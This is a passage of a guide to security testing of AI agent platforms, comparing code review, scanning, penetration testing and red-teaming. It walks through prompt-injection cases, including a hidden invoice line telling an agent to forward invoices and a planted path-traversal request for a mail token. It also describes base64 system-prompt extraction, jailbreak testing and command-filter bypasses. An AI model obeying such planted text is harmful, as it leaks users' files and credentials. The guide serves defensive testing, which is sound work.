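# Security testing for AI agent platforms: code review, vulnerability scanning, penetration testing and red-team exercises compared

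## AI agent platforms and the four types of security test

An AI agent platform, such as Dify, LangFlow or Coze, is the software and services an organisation uses to build and run AI agents. In an agent, a language model chooses actions and ordinary code carries them out, using tools, data and credentials that the organisation supplies. Because an agent can act on material from outside, a weakness in the platform may let an attacker read files, send mail or spend money in someone else's name. Organisations look for such weaknesses with four kinds of test. Security code review examines source code and configuration. Vulnerability scanning automatically checks systems against a list of known weaknesses or stock attacks. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to exploit weaknesses within an agreed scope and time. A red-team exercise is an authorised attack with a set goal. All four are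 older than AI agents and need some adapting to test systems that contain a language model.

### One request, from user to tool and back

Here is roughly what happens when an accounts clerk types, "Find the invoice Harlow Printing sent last week and enter it in the ledger."

1. The platform checks who the clerk is and accepts the request.
2. It assembles the model's input: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the clerk's words, any notes saved from earlier sessions, and a list of the tools on offer.
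3. The model returns text. In this case the text is a structured request to call the mail-search tool with a certain sender and date. The model cannot open the mailbox itself.
4. A tool connector, the code that lets an agent use an outside service or run commands, does the search. It logs in to the mail server with a stored credential, typically an access token.
5. The platform adds the email and its attachment to the model's input and calls the model again.
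6. The model asks for the ledger tool, and a second connector writes the entry with a second credential. Once the model asks for no more tools, the platform shows the clerk its final text.

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an application to discover and call tools. An MCP server lists each tool with a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of its inputs. The model uses those descriptions to choose tools.

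The email is the obvious entry point for outside content. Trent (2026), in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, also lists documents, tool outputs, retrieved search results and messages from other agents. Tool descriptions are easier to overlook, but an outsider who writes an MCP server also writes part of the model's input. So does an outsider who writes a skill, which is an installable package of instructions and code that adds an ability to an agent.

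All of this reaches the model as text, alongside the clerk's request, and the model cannot reliably distinguish legitimate instructions from the rest. Suppose the invoice contains a line in white type telling the agent to forward the last ten invoices to a given address. If the model follows it, the mail connector sends them with a valid token, and the mail server has no reason to reject them. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content an agent reads to make it act against its user's or operator's wishes. A sterner system prompt is a weak defence. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Security* that limits have to be in the code that executes a tool call, because a limit written only in a prompt fails just when hostile content is steering the model away from it. Their paper is about AI systems that do penetration testing, but the argument applies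 to the clerk's agent with little change.

### Four layers, four kinds of evidence

An attacker can target the clerk's agent in several ways, which *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts into four layers. The paper is about AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source set of testing tools from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, and mainly argues that the layers differ in what it takes to prove a weakness exists.

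Infrastructure means the model servers, web consoles, gateways and configuration files used for hosting. One example of a weakness is a server running Ollama, a program for hosting language models on one's own machines, that is open to the network without a password. Anyone who can reach it can use up expensive processor time and perhaps steal or tamper with the models. To prove the exposure, a tester needs only a recognisable response from outside, which Yang and colleagues call signature evidence. Reading Ollama's source code would not prove it, because the fault lies in how somebody set up the server.

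The next layer holds the tools and protocols: connectors, MCP servers and skills. Command injection is a typical flaw. For example, if a connector pastes a file name from outside into a system command, a command hidden in that name runs on the server. Checking for a fixed pattern can't establish whether a connector has this flaw, so a person or a model has to follow the value from where it enters to where the code executes it. Skills raise a similar problem, because whether an action is suspicious depends on the skill's purpose. Reading a file of stored secrets may be legitimate in a skill that manages configuration but suspicious in an unrelated one. The evidence at this layer is semantic, because it depends on what the code and its descriptions mean.

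Weaknesses in agent behaviour show up only when the agent runs. An agent might refuse to reveal its system prompt, then print it in full when a tester asks for it in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. The transcript is evidence of the weakness, and testers can strengthen it with a canary, a unique string that they plant somewhere the agent should not go. If a tester puts a canary on a web page, induces the agent to fetch that page and finds the string in the reply, the attack clearly worked. The attacker's message alone is not proof. In tests of live MCP servers, Yang and colleagues count a response containing the database's contents as a finding, but not an attempted database attack by itself.

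The last part to test is the model, which should refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this refusal, such as an encoded request for instructions on making a weapon. A single exchange is weak evidence of how robust a model is, so testers need statistics from many attempts. AI-Infra-Guard takes about 7,200 harmful prompts from sixteen collections, disguises them with various attack techniques, and uses a second model to judge the replies. It then reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

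Yang and colleagues derive a working rule from this, which is to test each layer with the least resource-intensive method that can produce the evidence it requires. This is a design argument from the makers of a tool, not an experimental result. Its core is still hard to dispute, because a version check cannot reveal whether an agent leaks its system prompt, however often it is repeated.

Real platforms don't pair each layer with one kind of evidence so neatly, though. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same poisoned invoice might fail nine times and work on the tenth. AI-Infra-Guard's agent tester stops probing for a given type of finding as soon as it confirms one instance, which is enough to show that the problem can occur. An organisation that wants to know how often it occurs, or whether a fix has made it rarer, also needs repeated trials of agent behaviour.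 Prompt injection also involves more than one layer. A code reviewer can find a poisoned tool description by reading it, but the harm appears only in the agent's behaviour. None of the four layers includes the people who are supposed to notice an attack, which matters for red-team exercises.

For names for the things that go wrong, many testers turn to OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, set out ten:

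- hijacking of an agent's goal
- misuse of its tools
- abuse of identity and privilege
- compromised supply chains
- unexpected code execution
- poisoned memory
- insecure messages between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of the trust people place in agents
- rogue agents

They describe these as problems people have already experienced, and they link six of them to named incidents. In one, EchoLeak, hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. The list came out in December 2025 and is still in use. OWASP (2026) announced in September that its newer list, for language-model applications in general, includes mappings to it.

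That newer list puts prompt injection first, as practitioners have for three editions running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the number of recorded incidents as relatively low, so the ranking relies on expert judgement, and incident records may well lag behind. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement, says expert opinion and the incident record match most clearly on excessive agency, the third entry, which concerns agents with more tools and permissions than they need.

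### Names and scores for vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to read data they should not, change it, or stop a system working (breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability, respectively). When a vulnerability in a named product becomes public, it usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, which consists of "CVE", a year and a serial number. People can use it to match a vendor's notice, a scanner's output and a patch to the same flaw. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether an attacker can work over a network, whether they need an account first, and how much damage follows. In versions 3 and 4, a score of 9.0 or above is critical.

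Neither covers an agent platform completely. CVE identifiers are assigned to flaws in published products, so a flaw in a connector that a company wrote for itself will normally have none, and neither will a decision to give the mail tool access to every mailbox. Severity ratings can also mislead. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), the general testing guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a file server that a scanner rates a moderate risk because it sends passwords unencrypted. If the server is public and uses no passwords, the real risk is much lower. The guide adds that scanners have often used their own scales, some with three levels and some with five, and that several low-rated weaknesses can add up to a serious one.

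Prompt injection makes severity even harder to score, because the damage depends heavily on what the agent can do. A planted sentence that only spoils a summary in one agent could cause another to transfer money. Test reports list findings, each of which is a weakness with its evidence and a severity. A critical finding is one in the highest class of the organisation's severity scale, so a count of critical findings means little until the organisation has chosen a scale and said how it rates weaknesses that have no CVE.

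### What each test is

The clerk's agent shows how the tests differ. A code reviewer reads the mail connector's source code and sees that it pastes attachment names into a system command. The reviewer may be a person, a rule-based tool or an AI model. Code review doesn't require running anything, and the finding identifies a specific line in a file.

A scanner is given a network address and perhaps a login. It identifies the software running there and its version, checks them against a list of known vulnerabilities, and reports any match with its CVE identifier. A match does not establish that an attacker could exploit the vulnerability on that server. Scarfone and colleagues warn that scanners often report vulnerabilities that do not exist, and say someone with expertise should interpret the output.

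A penetration tester gets an agreed scope, a deadline and often an ordinary user's account. For example, the tester might email in an invoice whose file name contains a command, get the command to run, find the mail token on the server and open the finance director's inbox. The tester delivers a demonstrated attack, including its steps and consequences. Noumi and colleagues say such a test is valuable because it chains several low-severity findings into one exploit that has a business impact and that a developer can act on.

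A red team is given a goal, such as getting a false payment into the ledger, and rules about what is off limits. It might reach the goal by planting text in an invoice or by phoning the clerk. Because the team needs only one route, it will leave many weaknesses undiscovered. If the security staff do not know about the exercise, it also tests whether they notice the attack and measures the time to detect, which runs from the attacker's first action until the defenders recognize an attack.

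| Test | Question it answers | What the tester is given | Who or what does the work | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security code review | Does the code or configuration contain a weakness? | Source code, configuration, tool descriptions, skill packages | People, rule-based tools or AI models | Findings tied to places in the code |
| Vulnerability scanning | Does a known weakness or stock attack apply to this system? | Addresses, sometimes logins | Automated tools, with a person to interpret | A list of matches with severities, or a success rate for stock attacks |
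| Penetration test | Can someone exploit weaknesses within this scope, and how far would they get? | Scope, time limit, often a user account | Skilled testers with tools, or AI agents | Demonstrated attacks, with steps and impact |
| Red-team exercise | Can an attacker reach this goal, and does anyone notice? | A goal and rules of engagement | Attackers, human or automated; sometimes unwarned defenders | The route taken, an attack success rate, a time to detect |

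These definitions stay close to those in NIST's testing guide, Special Publication 800-115. The guide dates from September 2008, well before AI agent platforms existed, but NIST has not replaced it, and NIST's *News & Updates* page records no revision between August 21 and December 2, 2026. The guide separates review techniques, which people mostly carry out by hand on documents, logs, rules and configuration, from techniques that identify targets and their possible vulnerabilities, such as scanning. A third group, which includes penetration testing, confirms whether a vulnerability is real. The guide also describes covert tests, which are close to red-team exercises. Senior management knows about the attack, but the IT staff do not. These tests are meant to show what damage an adversary could do, and the testers typically get in through the most basic weaknesses available.

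The 2008 guide does not include any test of a model's behaviour. Noumi and colleagues divide security testing into static analysis of source code, dynamic analysis of the running application, penetration testing and AI red-teaming. Anyone comparing proposals from testing firms is likely to see these terms too, and they do not correspond exactly to the older ones. Dynamic analysis overlaps with vulnerability scanning, but the tool also logs in, explores the application and feeds it unexpected input, so it can find flaws that nobody has catalogued. Their AI red-teaming attacks the model inside the product and does not involve the defenders.

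### Two confusions of name

"Red teaming" has two meanings, and what an organisation gets for its money depends on which one is meant. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces the American use of the term to Cold War military simulations, in which a red team played the enemy and a blue team played the home side. Security professionals adopted the term for attacks on buildings and networks, and AI developers adopted it from them.

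In security, a red-team exercise targets an organisation. NIST's glossary describes a *red team exercise* as a "simulated adversarial attempt to compromise organizational missions or business processes". The corresponding NIST control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises*, extends penetration testing to the organisation's ability to defend itself, and allows testers to deceive staff as well as attack machines.

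AI red-teaming targets a model or an agent. In a typical exercise, as CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* describes it, testers learn what the target is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly, changing strategy, until it does it or they give up. The paper adds that participants in a CSET workshop knew of no agreed best practices for these exercises. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites a systematic review which found that AI and cybersecurity red-teamers work mostly independently. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that AI red-teaming has narrowed to flaws in individual models and neglects the systems and people around them. This is a serious gap for an agent platform, where the damage comes through tools and credentials that the model alone does not have.

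A purchaser who asks for "red teaming" could receive a test of the agent's behaviour or a test of the defenders' detection and response. Both are legitimate, but coaxing an agent into leaking its system prompt does not show whether security staff would spot a stolen token. The contract should specify the goal of the exercise and whether it includes one or both kinds of test.

The word "scan" is used even more loosely. AI-Infra-Guard alone has an Infra-Scan, an MCP-Scan and an Agent-Scan. Infra-Scan compares software versions and responses with a list, which is vulnerability scanning in the ordinary sense. When MCP-Scan is given source code, it has a language model read the code for flaws, which is security code review. Agent-Scan converses with a live agent and tries to manipulate it, which is an automated red-team exercise against agent behaviour. Yang and colleagues call the entire framework,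 including the version checks, "red teaming" in their report's subtitle.

Other products sold as scans send a model a fixed set of attack prompts and count how many succeed. This is still vulnerability scanning, with stock attacks in place of known flaws, but the result is a success rate and may not include any CVEs. Some vendors sell the same thing as red teaming. The blog post *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater* contrasts weeks of trying to break a system from different angles with running a benchmark of prompts from the internet, and recommends asking anyone who says their system has been red-teamed what they mean by it. A more specific question for a vendor of either product is whether the attacker chose each message based on the agent's last reply or followed a list written before seeing the agent.

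## Security code review

A security code review can start before the platform is deployed, and sometimes before its code is written. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP01 Integrate AI-powered vulnerability scanning across the development lifecycle*, which also promotes AWS's own review product, recommends starting with the design documents, because a flaw costs least to fix at that stage. Most reviews start later, with a whole code repository or a pull request (a developer's proposed change to the code).

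### From choosing the code to recording the fix

Reviewers first choose code by risk, since nobody reads an entire platform with equal care. The riskiest code on an agent platform handles outside content and can also run commands, open files, send messages or spend money. Tool connectors usually do both. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) narrows 119 CVE records to 24 genuine vulnerabilities in MCP software, most of them critical or high in severity. Most were command injection, remote code execution or path traversal, in which an attacker uses a crafted file path to get outside the folder a program should stay in.

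The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested AI reviewers on past vulnerabilities at their employer, Airbnb. One model often passed one-line parameter changes, new feature flags and configuration edits without opening any files. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri consider these the changes that most often introduce authorisation flaws unnoticed.

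Next, the reviewer traces untrusted input from where it enters the code (the source) to the dangerous operations it can reach (the sinks). In an agent, the arguments of a tool call are a source because, although the model wrote them, an attacker may have dictated them through a planted instruction. *MCPGuard* (2025) points out that MCP servers typically pass these arguments straight to the underlying tool. The reviewer must also trace whatever the tool returns, because it becomes part of the model's next input.

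The reviewer next checks permissions by finding the code at each entry point that decides whether the user may perform the requested action. A connector's credential often grants more access than the user has, so this check should rely on the identity from the login session and never on model output. The reviewer also examines isolation, meaning which files, networks and tokens an attacker could reach after taking over the component.

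The findings described so far are only suspicions until someone confirms them. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts findings into three levels that any review could use. A candidate is a plausible path from source to sink. A reported finding adds a sketch of an attack and its expected effect. A confirmed finding is one where a person ran the attack in an isolated sandbox and saw that effect. Agreement among reviewers is no substitute for this test. In a case from *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to object, unanimously agreed that the OpenSSL library had a particular decryption flaw, but a single experiment showed that it did not.

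Finally, the reviewer records the flaw's location, the path from source to sink, the evidence, the severity and the fix, along with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. These records can also be used to evaluate AI reviewers, because a confirmed flaw is present in the code just before its fix and absent just after. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri built such an evaluation from Airbnb's old tickets, and any organisation with a decent archive of fixes could do the same before buying an AI reviewer.

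### What to read besides ordinary code

Much of what determines an agent's security is in settings and prose, which a conventional code review might skip.

| What to read | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Tool wrappers | Arguments that reach a file path, command, database query or web request unchecked |
| Command filters | Lists of forbidden words, and other ways to get the same effect |
| Sandbox and network settings | Folders the process can write to, hosts it can contact, administrator rights |
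| Credential handling | Tokens in code, logs or old versions of files; one shared token for all users; permissions the tool does not need |
| System prompts | Secrets in the text; rules that no code enforces |
| Tool descriptions | Instructions to the model that have nothing to do with the tool; claims the code does not match |
| Skill packages | Installation scripts, downloads, encoded or compressed files, actions the stated purpose does not call for |

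Command filters deserve particular suspicion. Zha and colleagues describe an MCP server with one tool that runs commands unless they contain forbidden strings such as `rm` (delete), and another that writes files. An attacker writes the forbidden command into a script, then asks the first tool to run the script. The filter checks only the script's name, so it misses the command inside. IBM's testers found another command-filter flaw, which the section on penetration testing describes.

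Neither tool in that example looks broken in isolation, and neither calls the other in the code. They are linked only because a model or user can call them in sequence. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 such chains on nine of 100 sampled servers. When they ran only the last tool of each chain from the same starting state, they could not reproduce the harm in any of the 19 cases. A reviewer who reads one tool at a time would probably miss most of these chains, so it helps to check what the other tools could do with each tool's output.

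### A file path chosen by the model

Suppose the accounts clerk's platform has a tool for opening saved attachments. The example is invented, but path traversal is common in real connectors.

```python
BASE = "/srv/agent/files"

def read_attachment(path):
    full = os.path.join(BASE, path)
    return open(full).read()
```

The model supplies `path`, normally something like `8841/harlow-invoice.txt`, where 8841 is the clerk's user number. An attacker could email an invoice containing a hidden instruction for the agent to open `../../../etc/mail-agent/token` and quote the contents in its reply. Each `..` moves up one folder, so the program would leave `/srv/agent/files` and open the mail connector's token. The wrapper would then return the token to the model, which could put it in an email.

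The reviewer can't tell from this code whether the model would obey the hidden line, but that doesn't matter much because the wrapper shouldn't depend on the model refusing. The permission check reveals another flaw. The function isn't given the requester's identity, so the path `9020/salaries.txt` opens a colleague's file without any `../`.

To confirm the path traversal flaw, the reviewer uses an isolated copy of the platform and puts a file containing a canary string outside the permitted folder. The reviewer then calls the wrapper directly with the file's path, which doesn't require a model. If the wrapper returns the string, the flaw is real.

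A tempting fix is to reject any path that contains `..`. It fails, because Python's `join` discards the base folder when the other part is an absolute path, so `/etc/mail-agent/token` still works. A better fix finds the real location first and then compares it with the folder this user is allowed to read:

```python
BASE = Path("/srv/agent/files")

def read_attachment(path, session):
    root = (BASE / session.user_id).resolve()
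    full = (BASE / path).resolve()
    if not full.is_relative_to(root):
        raise PermissionError("outside this user's folder")
    return full.read_text()
```

`resolve` follows every `..` and every link to another file before the comparison. The platform fills in `session` from the clerk's login, and the model cannot set it. The reviewer might also recommend running the wrapper under an account that has no access to the mail token, so that the next mistake does less damage. The record of the fix includes four tests. Three check that the wrapper rejects the path with dots, the absolute path and the colleague's file, and the fourth checks that the clerk's own invoice still opens.

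### How people, rules and models reach a finding

Human reviewers can use their knowledge of what the software is for. Someone who knows the finance department, for example, will see that a clerk shouldn't be able to read salaries, even if no line of code looks wrong. But reviewers also miss a lot. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. None found all its known vulnerabilities, and more experienced developers did not reliably do better. Reviewers on careful projects also miss flaws. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 cases from nine projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all were changes that introduced a vulnerability, and all had passed whatever review the project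 applied. These cases don't give a detection rate for human reviewers, because nobody counted the flaws that reviewers caught.

Rule-based static analysis compares code with predefined patterns, without running it. More elaborate versions follow data from source to sink. It is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it often flags dangerous functions that no attacker can reach. To find where outside input enters, analysers usually rely on models of common web frameworks. MCP servers register their tools in many other ways, as *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) explains, so an analyser may miss the entry point. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), a static analyser caught both of the deliberately vulnerable test servers written in Python but none of the seven in JavaScript, because it could not parse JavaScript properly. Running those seven in a sandbox exposed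 them all. This was a very small test of one tool, but it is easy to take a clean report as evidence that code is safe when the analyser could not read the code.

An AI reviewer is a language model with tools for opening and searching files. It reads some code, chooses what to read next, and continues until it writes a report. It can follow a value across files and judge whether a description fits its code, without needing a rule for the particular flaw. It can also miss or misjudge flaws in code it has read. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri examined the step-by-step records of three models. Sonnet 4.6 sometimes treated a safeguard on a neighbouring function as covering the one in question. In another case, it described code that let any caller bypass authorisation as an unconventional coding approach. GPT-5.5 identified the security problem in the same code, but three times it read a file containing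 a well-known unsafe way of loading data and reported nothing.

### Criteria in plain language

Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard uses an AI model to audit a connector's source code. It first gathers information about the project, then looks for flaws, and finally rechecks the candidates to drop false alarms. To find flaws, the model follows ten rules written in ordinary language. Each rule defines a kind of vulnerability, lists the code patterns that suggest it, and states when the model must not report it. The rules cover familiar problems, such as command injection and hardcoded passwords, as well as problems specific to tool connectors, such as hidden instructions in a tool's description.

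Exclusions take up a good part of each rule because Yang and colleagues at Tencent found that over-reporting was the main failing of an AI auditor. Under all ten rules, the model should discard or downgrade flaws that an attacker cannot trigger remotely, such as a command built from command-line arguments. This exclusion makes sense for ordinary software but is riskier on a platform whose agent can run command-line programs, because a remote attacker may be able to choose those arguments through a planted instruction. Operators of such platforms should probably change the exclusion.

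An AI auditor that reads untrusted code can be vulnerable to prompt injection. For example, an attacker might write a comment saying that the audit is complete or that the next function has already passed review. AI-Infra-Guard's system prompt therefore instructs the model to treat file contents as data, never to let them change the audit plan or suppress a finding, and to watch for encoded instructions. The surrounding program adds limits that do not depend on the model's judgement. It records what the model reads as material for analysis, which cannot add tasks or end the audit, and it blocks access to files outside the project. Still, a comment could persuade the model that a flaw is harmless. The Illinois group behind the 265 cases cites other research in which persuasive descriptions of a change biased AI reviewers.

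The review of a skill mainly checks whether the package does what it claims to do and nothing else. A quick text search first finds clues, such as a script that downloads and immediately runs a program, or code that reads a folder of login keys. The model then examines the clues in context, without running the skill, and checks download addresses against Tencent's threat intelligence. It classifies the skill as normal, suspicious (risky, but with unclear intent) or malicious.

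Tencent's benchmark for this task, SkillTrustBench, has 5,520 cases drawn from 62,652 marketplace skills. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the underlying model, the auditor caught 99.7% of the skills it should have flagged and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the harmless ones. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it caught 96.4% and wrongly flagged 1.2%. The false-alarm rate was highest with GPT-5.5, at 18.7%.

Precision, the share of flagged skills that were actually bad, was 97% with Opus 4.6, but the published rates are only consistent with each other if about seven in ten of the scored skills were bad. Precision would be much lower where bad skills are rare. If one skill in a hundred were bad, then out of 10,000 skills the same auditor would flag nearly all of the 100 bad ones and about 656 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 13% of its warnings would be right. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the share would be about 45%, but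 it misses a few more bad skills, so the better choice depends on how many warnings people can check.

### Detection and false alarms in 2026

The largest recent test of AI reviewers on real code changes is SecPRBench, which the Illinois group built from its 265 cases. Each reviewer got the change, its description and the full repository, but no hint about the flaw. A finding counted only if the reviewer explained the flaw's cause correctly. Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws, GPT-6 sol 76.2%, GLM 5.3 74.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 74.0%, a statistical tie. The other four models ranged from 59.2% down to 32.5%. There were 23 flaws that no model found.

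In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that held the flaw but described a different fault. In one nine-line change to the curl program, the code kept using memory after releasing it. All eight models commented on the right file, but four reported that the memory was never released, and the GPT models called the line a logic error. A developer who trusts such a report will look in the right file but may fix the wrong thing. The models detected about seven in ten flaws when the cause lay in one file, but fewer than four in ten when it spanned five or more.

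Security-specific tooling did not reliably help models find flaws. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin had a detection rate 8.3 percentage points lower than the same model in OpenAI's ordinary coding tool, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's detection rate by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, at about ten times the typical cost. Buyers should ask for results from the complete product, because the model's name is a weaker guide to performance than they might expect.

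SecPRBench provides limited evidence about agent platforms. Its projects are written in C, C++ and Rust, whereas most MCP servers use TypeScript or Python. It also doesn't measure false alarms, because a report that matches no known flaw may be a real discovery.

The Airbnb test has the second limit too, but its code is closer to everyday business software. It used older models. On 40 pull requests that had introduced a vulnerability, GPT-5.5 found 52%, Sonnet 4.6 32% and Opus 4.7 18%. When the models audited whole repositories containing 49 known vulnerabilities, they found 61%, 71% and 37% respectively. The samples are small, and after correction for multiple comparisons only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on pull requests is statistically significant. The instructions also differed. For pull requests, the models were told to prefer silence over noise. For repositories, they were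 told to map entry points, trace data and check access controls in turn, which could explain why every model explored about twice as much in those audits. When Sonnet 4.6 missed the listed vulnerability in a repository audit, it reported an average of five other issues, many of which may have been genuine.

Zha and colleagues provide the best comparison of false alarms in tool connectors. They ran several tools on the same 100 MCP servers and tried to reproduce every report in a sandbox.

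| Reviewer | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep (fixed rules) | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Language model alone | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |

SCAN-MCP, built by Zha and colleagues, finds the code behind each tool, uses a model to propose attacks and cite supporting lines of code, then uses ordinary software to reject inconsistent proposals. It won on their own test, which is not surprising. A Cisco scanner made only two reports, both wrong. Some of SCAN-MCP's unconfirmed reports may still be correct, because they needed a login or storage service that the sandbox lacked.

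When Zha and colleagues turned off SCAN-MCP's filters, the number of reports rose from 150 to 519 and the confirmed share fell to 32%, but the tool found 44 more real flaws. AI-Infra-Guard, despite its many false positives, found 43 confirmed flaws that SCAN-MCP missed. A team with time to check reports could reasonably turn the filters off or run both tools.

Anthropic (2026), a dashboard of flaws that Claude models found in open-source software, shows much higher precision. By November 2, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and judged 94.2% of those reviewed to be real. The models were stronger than the one in Zha and colleagues' comparison, and the definition of a true positive was different. Anthropic's includes duplicates and real bugs that a project's maintainers will not fix, for example because attackers normally can't reach the code. Anthropic calls the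 number of patches, 629 so far, a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact.

AI reviewers' severity ratings are less reliable. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for the security vendor VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. Garrity also reports that only one of five vulnerabilities reported in curl remained after the project's maintainers reviewed them. A person should re-rate an AI reviewer's findings before anyone counts the critical ones.

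Little comparable data exists for human reviewers on the same code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found 2,000 bugs in Cloudflare's systems, and that Cloudflare's team considers its false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. This is a customer's judgement, and the post gives no rate for either the model or the testers.

### What reading code leaves open

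Even a perfect code review covers only the code in the repository. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of internet-facing MCP servers, notes that the running platform may use an older version, sit behind a wrapper that changes its behaviour, or have settings its operator applied by hand. Noumi and colleagues add that source analysis alone never confirms that an attacker can reach a flaw in the running application.

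Code review also doesn't show how the model behaves. For example, a reviewer can see that no code enforces a system prompt's rule against forwarding invoices outside the company, but can't tell how often the model would break that rule.

An operator can't review code it doesn't have, such as the code behind a hosted model or a supplier's remote MCP server. Even when the source is available, it may not be enough. SCAN-MCP could not match 9,654 of 90,200 tools to the code behind them, and some servers generate their tool definitions only when they run. AI-Infra-Guard has a mode for remote servers that works without source code. It reads the tool descriptions the server advertises, calls the tools and examines the responses. This can reveal a poisoned description, because the model receives the same text, but the server's owner can change that text after the audit.

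## Vulnerability scanning

A vulnerability scan examines the system as installed, so it can catch old software versions and settings changed by hand that a code review misses. It is fast and repeatable, but it reports only problems that are on its list of known problems.

### A scan from start to finish

Suppose the accounts clerk's company built its invoice agent on Langflow, an open-source tool for assembling agents on a visual canvas, and the server runs version 1.12.8.

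The scan starts with a list of assets, which should include the Langflow console, the model server, every MCP server, the databases, and the machines or containers they run on. Companies usually compile this list from cloud accounts, network records and a sweep of their own IP addresses, which uses a tool to find open ports on each one.

Next, the scanner identifies the product running at each address, a step testers call fingerprinting. AI-Infra-Guard's rule for Dify looks for a page titled "Dify" or for the product's browser-tab icon. The tool sends a separate request for the version only after it finds a match. Getting the version takes more steps for some products, such as MLflow, which tracks machine-learning experiments. The tool has to load MLflow's front page, find the script it refers to, download the script and search it for a version number. A scanner can therefore identify a product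 without finding its version.

The scanner then looks for known vulnerabilities in that version. IBM, which makes Langflow, published a bulletin on October 28, 2026, about four flaws in versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. According to KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026), two of them score 9.8 and need no account to exploit, and only version 1.13.0 fixes them. The company's server runs an affected version, so the scanner should report all four.

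A configuration check looks for insecure settings that a version number doesn't reveal. In Langflow 1.12.8, for example, an auto-login setting that is on by default makes every visitor an administrator without a password. The check also looks for default passwords, storage that anyone can read, and files or pages that expose keys. It should also cover the containers in which agents run code. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a proprietary agent platform in which the testers got inside one such container. The container had no limits on outbound connections, its environment variables pointed to internal services, and it still held data from earlier sessions. A configuration scan could have looked for the first two problems without any attack.

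An analyst then has to remove the false alarms by confirming the version on the server, checking whether the affected component is in use, and finding out whether the supplier has fixed the old version without changing its number, as Linux distributions often do. Sometimes the CVE itself is wrong. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them, yet they had still reached the US government's official database.

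The remaining findings go to whoever can fix them, with the address, the evidence, the severity and the version to install. Severity alone is a poor way to order this list. CVE disclosures for 2026 passed 100,000 in November, and Abdullahi (2026) argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that teams also need to consider whether attackers are using a flaw, how exposed the system is, and what the business would lose. A Langflow server open to the internet should therefore be fixed before an identical copy on an isolated test machine. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The section on success criteria covers deadlines for fixing them.

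### With a login and without one

A scan without a login shows the open ports, public pages and displayed version numbers that a stranger on the same network could find. With auto-login switched off, the clerk's platform might show little more than a login page.

A scanner with an account on the machine can list the installed packages and read the configuration files instead of inferring versions from web pages. With an account on the web application, it can reach the flow editor, the tool settings and the credential store. Scans with a login find vulnerable software whether or not outsiders can reach it, so an operator also needs scans without a login to show what outsiders can reach. The scanner's account should be read-only where possible, because its password is another secret that an attacker could steal.

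Scans also differ in what they read:

| Target | What the scanner reads | Possible finding on an agent platform | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | Lists of the packages a program uses | A connector built on an MCP library with a known flaw | Flaws in the company's own code |
| Containers | System packages, application packages and files in an image | An access key left in the image | Settings that someone applies when the container starts |
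| Cloud settings | The provider's records of permissions, networks and storage | A firewall rule that opens the model server to the internet | Flaws in the software behind the firewall |
| Running web services | Replies to requests | A console with no password | Pages the scanner cannot find or open |

### Why ordinary scanners miss agent software

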